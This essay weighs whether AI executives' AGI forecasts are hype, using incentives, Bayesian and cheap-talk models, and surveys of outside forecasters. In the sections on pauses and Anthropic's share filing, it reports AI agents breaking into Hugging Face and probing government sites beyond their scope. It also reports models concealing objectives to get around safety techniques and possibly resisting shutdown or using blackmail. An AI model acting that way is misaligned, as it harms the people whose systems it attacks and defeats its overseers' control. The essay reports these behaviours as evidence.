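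This theory explains the OpenAI of ten years ago better than it explains the forecasts of 2026. Altman and Musk have both named a year, so neither is relying on an undefined future, though the theory still applies to some extent to Altman because he will judge his own forecast. The paper is also purely theoretical. Belsunces Gonçalves analyses statements by AGI's promoters but does not measure how much money those statements brought in. An honest forecast of a distant transformation would be just as hard to check today, so a forecast isn't shown to be hype by being hard to check.

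AI Now mainly objects to how people use the forecast. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because once someone accepts that AGI will solve a problem, any downside of building it looks small and any other solution looks like a waste of effort. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that humans aren't set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. AI Now takes him to imply that the world should build more data centres and let AGI deal with the climate.

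Suppose a company tells a town that a new data centre will add $200 a year to every household's electricity bill, and that AGI will cure cancer. The residents can't weigh one against the other without knowing how much this data centre improves the chance of a cure, or how much sooner it would bring one. AI Now is right that people often make the comparison without this information. But its objection would still hold if AGI arrived in 2028, so it is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive that soon.

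In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel complained that some critics of technology take a company's boasts at face value and turn them into warnings, which helps to advertise the product. He coined the word "criti-hype" for this. AI Now similarly thinks that warnings of human extinction portray flawed systems as all-powerful, and so encourage people to adopt those systems. Warnings from the company itself invite more suspicion, because a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that no other product is as powerful.

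Vinsel identified a real habit, but a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates the technology's power. Physicists who warned about the atomic bomb in 1945 described it as extremely powerful, and they were right. Someone who calls Amodei's warnings criti-hype still has to show that he overrates the technology.

### Calls to slow down, pauses and resignations

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the whole AI industry to slow down. AI leaders who only wanted money would have little reason to ask for this. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time for safety research.

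Anthropic gave up little by publishing the essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-offering documents, concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic has a decent reason for that condition, since a company that stopped alone would fall behind. But an industry-wide slowdown would also protect Anthropic's position and might reduce its spending on computers. The essay is therefore compatible with both sincere worry and self-interest.

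Amodei went further on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and to resist business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company has made such promises before. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack essay, traces how Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was supposed to set out when it would stop. From the start, the policy let the company revise commitments that competitors did not match. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced clear numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to *The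 end of voluntary pauses* in the newsletter Transformer.

The essay stresses that every step came at a higher valuation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's valuation kept rising and the same would have been true of a change at almost any time. The loosening itself is still a reason to give the new promise little weight until Anthropic delays something valuable because of it.

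OpenAI has delayed training and releasing valuable models. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. In September, after further incidents, it announced a broader pause, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

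A cancelled release costs OpenAI sales and gives its competitors time to catch up. It probably isn't advertising either, since few banks want an agent that exceeds its instructions. But OpenAI acted after its systems had attacked another company, so it may have been concerned mostly with legal liability. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI considers its present models hard to control, but poor evidence that Altman believes his date for AGI, because a company could find its agents dangerous and still think AGI was 15 years away.

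Anthropic also took an expensive stand on principle when it refused to give the US government blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Trump announced in February that he had told every federal agency to give up Anthropic's products, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. The refusal makes it harder to believe that Anthropic's leaders care only about money, but it is almost no evidence of when they expect AGI.

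The best evidence of sincerity comes from staff who gave something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that forbade him to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. He therefore probably lost much less than he expected, but he did not know that when he refused to sign.

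In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. It was widely known that Anthropic was preparing to go public, so he could guess that staying until it vested would pay.

On AI Now's theory, these warnings might still have helped the companies by making the technology sound powerful. But Coxon spoke just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Semafor wondered in response how the company's lawyers would describe the end of civilisation to investors. It is hard to believe that Anthropic wanted this. Both men gained attention, and Kokotajlo later founded an organisation that publishes AI forecasts, so he now has an interest of his own. Still, they gave up, or were ready to give up, far more than they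 could count on gaining. Their departures show what two insiders believed, but are weaker evidence of what their companies' executives believed.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, or S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The document includes the prospectus that investors read before they buy, so the company wants it to be attractive. But under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a false statement of an important fact or an omission that makes the document misleading, a liability that does not apply to what executives say on a podcast.

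The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The difference doesn't mean much. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, an expert on share offerings, notes that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Investors who lose money can sue over a danger the company hid, but are unlikely to sue because it warned too much, so legal liability does little to stop a company from exaggerating its risks. It also does little to keep forecasts accurate, because an honest opinion that turns out wrong generally doesn't count as a false statement.

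The more useful passages describe what is happening inside Anthropic now. The company states that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". According to Nolan, it also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned with human intentions may decline as a result. If Anthropic knew these statements were false, it would be taking a legal risk by making them. The first might please investors, but the others seem unlikely to help sell shares.

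When Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, it added that its internal estimates indicate it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, AI capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

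Anthropic's phrase "may imminently" is cautious. The company also says that none of its current models has been found to cross the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, and that it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the threshold has already been crossed. If she is right, Anthropic was more cautious in a document that carries liability than an informed outsider was on her blog, the opposite of what one would expect from hype. But the threshold is defined by the speed of progress, which could double and still leave AGI many years off if enough of the work remains.

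Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse or weaponise it or let it act with too much autonomy. It says that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail to stay in operation, and that a disaster could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The company also expects AI to disrupt the economy as earlier technologies did, but with effects "greater in magnitude", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. This is far vaguer than Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

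Most of the press treated these warnings as astonishing, but Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic for years, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He found it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks it wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

Amodei's own statements support him. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and that in September he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The phrase "could pose existential risks" fits a probability of 25%, but it would also fit one in a million. Before the filing, the website The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe catastrophe as regulatory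 exposure, reputational harm and liability. The prediction was partly right. Anthropic says that its models may develop too fast for adequate safeguards, and lists the consequences as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", but the filing also mentions the threat to humanity.

In Anthropic's video for investors, Amodei offered an "age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), and said that the company must manage the risks carefully. This counts against the view that AI companies talk about extinction in order to sell, because Anthropic would have led with extinction if such talk helped sell shares. The company does use danger to attract investors, but mainly as a reason to prefer Anthropic to its competitors. The founders tell prospective shareholders that they started the company largely to help the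 world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

AI Now's claim about investment is better supported. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. So investors were paying for a forecast of rapid progress as well as a business that already had billions in revenue.

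### Who bought the shares, and who gains from doubt?

In June, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because, as a public benefit corporation, it is legally required to balance their interests against a public purpose. If any did, demand from other investors more than offset it. On 18 November, Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company had reserved up to 20% of the shares for retail investors. The warnings clearly did not scare buyers away, but it is impossible to tell whether they attracted any, because there was no otherwise identical offering without them to compare.

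Six technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Four of them, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, design or make chips, and the other two, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, rent out computing power. They gain from faith in AI when Anthropic buys computing, and again if its shares rise. Google already held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. So Google, which employs Hassabis, profits if people believe his claim that AGI is two or three years away, even when they spend their money on a rival's product.

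Hinton saw a commercial interest behind Huang's attack on him. Nvidia sells more chips if people think AI is powerful, and it may sell fewer if they think AI is too dangerous to build quickly or to export to China. Huang's views that AGI has arrived and that talk of doom is hurtful both fit that interest closely.

Sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun, who says that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta to start a company that builds AI differently, so he stands to make money if he is right and can raise it more easily if investors agree with him. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell. AI Now campaigns against the harms that AI does today, and its case is easier to make if AGI is far away. Most of these stakes are tiny next to Nvidia's, but reputation can bias a forecaster as well as money. Someone who has said for ten years that AGI is a fantasy would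 find it embarrassing to change their mind.

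## How far should a speaker's interest lower our trust in a forecast?

Almost everyone who forecasts AGI in public gains something if others believe them, so if we ignored every interested speaker, we would have hardly anyone left to listen to. We should still make some allowance for interest, or we would have to accept Jensen Huang's word that AGI is already here.

### A motive does not refute a claim

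"Altman needs investors, so AGI isn't near" is a circumstantial ad hominem. It rejects a claim because the speaker's circumstances give him a reason to make it, like deciding that a roof is sound because the roofer who says it needs repair wants the work. The genetic fallacy is the broader mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and he was right about the ring even though dreams are a poor source of chemistry.

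It is a fallacy to use a speaker's motive to show that a claim is false. But a motive can be a good reason to give less weight to testimony, because the listener is relying on the speaker's word. Other people can examine the data when Amodei argues from scaling laws, and his shares in Anthropic don't affect whether those laws hold. But when Altman says "take our word for it", his interests matter because they affect the judgment and honesty that the listener has to rely on.

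A speaker's interest also matters a little when he gives an argument, because he chooses which facts to include. A company could publish ten accurate charts of rising test scores and leave out an eleventh that was flat. A reader who checked all ten would find no error and still get the wrong impression.

### How can a layperson choose between experts?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how someone without specialist knowledge can reasonably trust one expert more than another. He lists five kinds of evidence:

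- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people qualified to judge them think of them, including their degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as modest evidence that the first has greater expertise. He warns that a quick, smooth speaker may just be well coached. The heads of AI companies give interviews often, so their fluency is very weak evidence of expertise.

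Credentials are more useful, but they have to be in the right subject. Hassabis and Hinton both have Nobel prizes, which show that they are outstanding scientists, but neither won for predicting when a technology would arrive.

Goldman's rule on interests is narrower than many critics of the industry would like. It allows a layperson to trust one expert over another if they have excellent evidence that the second is biased, no such evidence about the first, and nothing else to go on. The AGI dispute rarely meets these conditions, since sceptics have interests too and there is other evidence. Guerrero (2016) considers the harder case in which every expert may have interests that differ from the listener's. Goldman also worries about bias across a whole field. Researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and outsiders will struggle to notice because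 the people they would ask share the habit.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the prediction was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something about the subject. But an AGI forecast for 2028 can't be checked until then, which is too late for a student choosing a degree now, so the student has to rely on how the same people did with earlier and smaller predictions.

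The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* turns similar criteria into questions for policy makers who can't judge a claim themselves but can judge which experts to believe. The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), however, questions whether laypeople can reliably reach better justified judgments this way, and recommends abandoning the problem. That doubt is reasonable when the criteria conflict. For example, Hassabis has superb credentials and a large financial interest, and Goldman's list gives a layperson no way to weigh one against the other.

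### A worked example

We can use probability to weigh a company's forecast, as in this example with illustrative numbers. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and then a company says that AGI is near. The company would be 95% likely to say this if it were true and 80% likely to say it if it were false.

In 1,000 situations like this one, AGI would be near in 200, and the company would say so in 190 of them. AGI would not be near in the other 800, but the company would say it was in 640 of them. The listener would therefore hear "near" 830 times, and it would be true in 190 of those cases, or 23%. The company's statement raises the listener's belief by only three percentage points, from 20% to 23%.

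Then a reviewer with no stake in the company examines its unreleased models and internal data. If AGI is near, the reviewer has a 70% chance of agreeing that it is; if AGI is not near, the chance is 20%. The reviewer therefore agrees in 133 of the 190 true cases and 128 of the 640 false ones, so agreement raises the probability that AGI is near to 133 out of 261, or 51%. Disagreement would lower it to about 10%.

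The reviewer is less likely than the company to recognise AGI when it is near, but the reviewer's agreement is much stronger evidence because it seldom comes when AGI is not near. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. The listener multiplies their existing odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

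| What the listener hears | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company says "near" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 20% to 23% |
| The company says "not near" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% to 6% |
| A company that almost always says "near" says it again | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 20% to 20% |
| After the company says "near", an independent reviewer agrees | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 23% to 51% |
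| After the company says "near", a reviewer who saw mostly its own charts agrees | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.17 | 23% to 26% |

If a company would say "near" just as often whether or not AGI was near, its forecast gives the listener no reason to move from 20%. The forecast would be a reason to go below 20% only if the company were more likely to say "near" when AGI was far away than when it was close.

Suppose a reader trusted the companies and raised her probability of near-term AGI from 20% to 60%, then learned that they would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. She should go back to 20% because she has lost her evidence for the increase, though the drop may feel like evidence against AGI. If she has other reasons to believe that AGI is near, such as test results, she should keep whatever confidence they support.

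If an AI company that was raising money announced that AGI was further away than it had thought, the announcement would be much more informative than its usual claim that AGI is near, because the company so rarely has a reason to say this. Goldman cites a similar pattern in research on new cancer drugs, where non-profit organisations' studies reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time and drug companies' studies only 5%.

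A reviewer's independence matters as much as their honesty. An honest reviewer who sees only charts the company selected will tend to agree with the company even when it is wrong. Goldman proves that a second opinion adds to the first only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who agrees equally often in both cases is a "non-discriminating reflector" and adds nothing, even if they agree only 40% of the time. So a listener needs to know what a reviewer was allowed to see as well as what they concluded.

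Nobody knows the true value of the company's 0.80, and much of the argument about hype is about that number. Someone who thinks the company would say "near" only 40% of the time when AGI is not near should raise their probability that it is near from 20% to 37%. But they would have to defend the 40%, and a firm belief that the executives are sincere isn't enough, because a sincere optimist may say "near" in almost every case.

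### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it has no direct downside for the speaker, doesn't bind them and can't be verified when they make it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk from an interested speaker can still carry information, but only in a vague form.

A simple version of their model shows why. Let *t* measure how close AGI is, from 0 (very far) to 1 (imminent), with every value equally likely. A company knows *t*. A listener, who doesn't, chooses how much to prepare, *a*, and wants *a* to match *t*, so her loss is (*a* − *t*)². The company wants her to prepare as though AGI were closer than it is by an amount *b*, the company's bias, so its loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)². Let *b* be 0.1.

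The listener can't rely on exact reports. If she believed them, a company that knew *t* was 0.5 would report 0.6. She would learn to subtract 0.1, so the company would report 0.7, and soon she could infer nothing from the numbers.

Two vague messages, "far" and "near", can work. Suppose the company says "far" when *t* is below some cutoff *x* and "near" when it is above. The listener's best response is to prepare for the middle of whichever range she hears, which is *x*/2 for "far" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "near". At the cutoff itself, the company must have no preference between the messages. So the response it wants there, *x* + *b*, must lie exactly halfway between the two responses it can get:

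*x* + *b* = (1 + 2*x*)/4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b* = 0.3.

So "far" means *t* is between 0 and 0.3, and the listener prepares at 0.15. "Near" means *t* is between 0.3 and 1, and she prepares at 0.65. A company that knows *t* is 0.2 would like her to prepare at 0.3. It would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "near" would move her to 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so it says "far".

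With this bias, the company can't credibly send a third message. By the same reasoning about cutoffs, each range must be 4*b*, or 0.4, longer than the one below it. Even if the lowest range had almost no length, three ranges would need 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole scale is only 1 long. With a bias of 0.02, the company could send up to five credible messages, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, it can't credibly say anything.

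So when a company with a moderate bias says "near", the listener should take it to mean little more than "not very far". If Hassabis were such a speaker, the change from "three to five years" to "two to three" might add almost no information. Still, the two vague messages cut the listener's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, so she is better off using them than ignoring them.

In some ways, the model understates how much a listener can learn in real life. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe several variants in which more information gets through. In one, a speaker who cares enough about seeming honest reveals everything. AI companies also speak year after year, and their customers can remember what they said. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers speakers who lose something by lying, which fits Anthropic's share filing better than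 it fits a podcast. Kartik contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. An audited test result is close to verifiable disclosure, and if a company could publish one but doesn't, a listener has reason to suspect that the result was disappointing.

In another way, the model is too generous, because it assumes that the company knows the truth. Nobody at Google DeepMind knows when AGI will arrive. Hassabis can reveal only his own opinion, which may be wrong even if he reports it perfectly.

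### Costly signals

Acts can be more convincing than words. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how a degree could persuade employers that a worker was able, even if the degree taught nothing useful. This works if studying is so much harder for less able workers that they don't find a degree worth getting. Even a large sacrifice therefore reveals nothing if it would be equally large for everyone. A founder who works 90 hours a week might expect AGI in 2028 or just want to build a good software business.

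Suppose an executive offers to bet $1 million at even odds that AGI, on a definition fixed in advance, will arrive by the end of 2030. He expects to gain $400,000 on average if he thinks the chance is 70%, but to lose $800,000 if he privately thinks it is 10%. A doubter would need a strong reason to make this bet, so an executive who makes it probably believes what he says.

Now suppose the bet makes headlines and brings his company $1 million in new business. The doubter comes out $200,000 ahead on average, so he will bet too, and observers can no longer tell him from the believer. The same problem affects resignations, pauses and public warnings, because they also attract attention. The problem depends on how much publicity the person expected when they acted, so unexpected fame doesn't make the act less sincere.

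Even if we could be certain that a speaker believes a forecast, the forecast could still be wrong. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts suffer from much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be true. That seems too pessimistic about experts who quickly find out whether they were right, as a mechanic does when the car starts. It is more worrying for people who forecast AGI, since they have had no earlier AGI to learn from.

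### Why a thousand insiders are not a thousand witnesses

The people who build the most advanced AI often expect AGI soon, and some outsiders find their forecasts persuasive. But someone who already thinks AGI is close has more reason to join a company trying to build it.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI within five years and 800 don't, and that all of them have seen the same evidence. If half of the believers but only a tenth of the doubters join AI companies, the companies employ 100 believers and 80 doubters. A survey of these employees would find that 56% expect AGI within five years, compared with 20% of all researchers. The numbers are again illustrative, but they show how selection alone can produce a majority without anyone lying or changing their mind.

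Selection is a weaker explanation when the same person's forecast changes. Hassabis has led DeepMind throughout, so his choice of employer can't explain why his range shortened during 2026. He may have learned something from models the public hasn't seen, or his colleagues or the race with other companies may have influenced him.

Shared information is another problem. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, even if he is usually right. Employees of AI companies think for themselves far more than these followers do, but they look at the same internal results, talk to one another every day and read the same forecasts. If those sources are misleading, many employees will be wrong in the same direction.

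By a standard formula from survey statistics, if *n* people's errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average forecast is only as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.2, which is not especially high, 100 employees count for about five independent forecasters. So do 10,000 employees, because adding people doesn't remove the errors they share.

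Agreement between companies is better evidence than agreement within one, but the companies' views are not independent. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI together, and Amodei worked there before he started Anthropic. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople may count experts as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that this is a bad default because the same third parties so often influence people in the same field. It would be a very bad default in AI, given these founders' shared history at OpenAI.

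An insider's agreement can still add evidence for a forecast. Goldman allows that a second expert may start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections that the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. If an engineer tries for a year to show that her company's forecast is wrong and fails, her failure is better evidence for the forecast than the agreement of a hundred colleagues who never tested it.

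### How much does money shift results?

Medicine has the best measurements of how interests affect what people report. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

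Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence for the first ratio as moderate in quality and the evidence for the second as low. For harmful side effects, the interval was too wide to show a difference (0.64 to 2.93).

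The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks, and they were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, which means hiding from people in a trial who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found an example in animal research on cholesterol-lowering drugs. The industry's studies measured smaller benefits, yet 18 of 19 drew conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that a reader should trust a company's measurements more than its summary of them.

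Companies might get better results partly because they pay for trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. A drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer paid, according to Drug Discovery News. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that only its maker funded, but in only one of three with other funding, ScienceBlog reports. Oostrom found that publication bias was an important cause, meaning that unwelcome results were less likely to be published.

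These figures don't translate directly into a discount for forecasts. Suppose that half of 100 drugs work, and that independent trials favour 35 of the 50 that work and 10 of the 50 that don't. If sponsored trials favour drugs 1.27 times as often, they would favour about 57 instead of 45. Even if none of the 12 extra drugs worked, a favourable sponsored trial would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, well below the 3.5 of an independent trial but above the 1.19 assumed for the AI company. People who give company forecasts no weight are therefore assuming a much stronger bias than Cochrane's average.

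It may be right to discount an AI executive's forecast more than a company-sponsored drug trial, because a trial has patients, a comparison group and results that someone has to count. An executive who names a year for AGI has only his own judgment to report, so his interests can affect it more. Publication also works differently, since a drug company can withhold a disappointing trial, whereas a cautious AI executive may talk freely and find that few journalists quote him.

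Researchers could measure the bias in medicine because most trial reports list their funders and there are thousands of trials to compare. If AGI arrives, it will arrive only once, and there is no comparable group of disinterested people who have seen AI companies' unreleased models. A doctor who distrusts a manufacturer's trial can often read an independent trial of the same drug, but someone who disregards everything OpenAI's staff say about their next model may have to wait until its release to learn anything about it.

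## What do forecasters outside the companies expect?

Thousands of academics, professional forecasters and amateurs, who have less to gain than the companies, have estimated when AGI or something like it will arrive. Most of their dates are later than Altman's or Amodei's. But these outsiders disagree with one another far more than the company leaders do, and their central estimates range from 2027 to 2098.

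### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the early results from 339 experts. The institute also questions superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. In spring 2026 it asked both groups about AGI, and it published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost.

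The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens at all. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert thinks AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. The same calculation gives a chance of about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they multiply medians from separate questions.

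AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading journals or conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 replies remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

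Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from volunteers. It asks about "weakly general AI" and, separately, about the "first general AI system". Some of its criteria for AGI include robotics, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did most of the drafting for that review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

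The fastest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded. On 10 November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new dates for two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate all white-collar work.

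| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Condition | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Machines can automate every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2098 | Portfolio |
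| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI as the institute defines it, with most of the panel agreeing | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | The same (80% likely) | 50% by 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None stated | August 2028 | Metaculus's list of AGI questions |
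| About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None stated | October 2032 | Metaculus's list of AGI questions |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |

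### Why the dates differ

As with the company leaders, some of the disagreement is about what to forecast. The AI Futures Project expects its two milestones to come close together because it thinks automated researchers would quickly build something better. Its dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows down, though its forecasters are calling for an industry-wide pause. If they get one, AI could arrive later than they forecast even if they were right about the technology.

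Definitions don't fully explain the gap between the two surveys. AI Impacts' researchers said 2042 and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts said 2050, but AI Impacts' question should have produced the later date. It covered every task, including plumbing, and required machines to be cheaper than people, while the institute left out physical work and allowed a machine to cost five times as much. AI Impacts also asked 16 months earlier, when AI was weaker. The institute's rule that most of the panel must agree may add a few years, but the two groups also seem to hold different views. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

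The strangest gap is within the AI Impacts survey, where the forecast date for automating all occupations was 56 years later than the date for all tasks. It should be no later, because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task that a dentist does, they can do dentistry. According to the survey report, the reason for such a large gap is unknown, though the definitions and wording may contribute.

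Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, which would explain a delay. But *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* says that AI Impacts asks when automation becomes feasible, so slow adoption shouldn't count. Perhaps respondents accept "every task" easily because it is abstract, while "every occupation" makes them picture a priest or a nursery teacher and think of obstacles. If so, many respondents have no settled view for either question to measure.

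The gap makes the survey easy to quote selectively. A commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* tells readers to trust outside experts over chief executives, and cites 2116 as the year by which experts give AI a 50% chance of automating all human jobs. That figure comes from the 2023 round, in which respondents gave 2047 for all tasks. An enthusiast could just as accurately quote only 2047. For an earlier round, AI Impacts recommended combining the two questions and reporting a range, which is harder to quote but reflects the researchers' views much more faithfully. That range gave a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

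Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and others for the chance by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, this sort of difference in framing can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years. So a five-year difference between two surveys may come from the framing alone.

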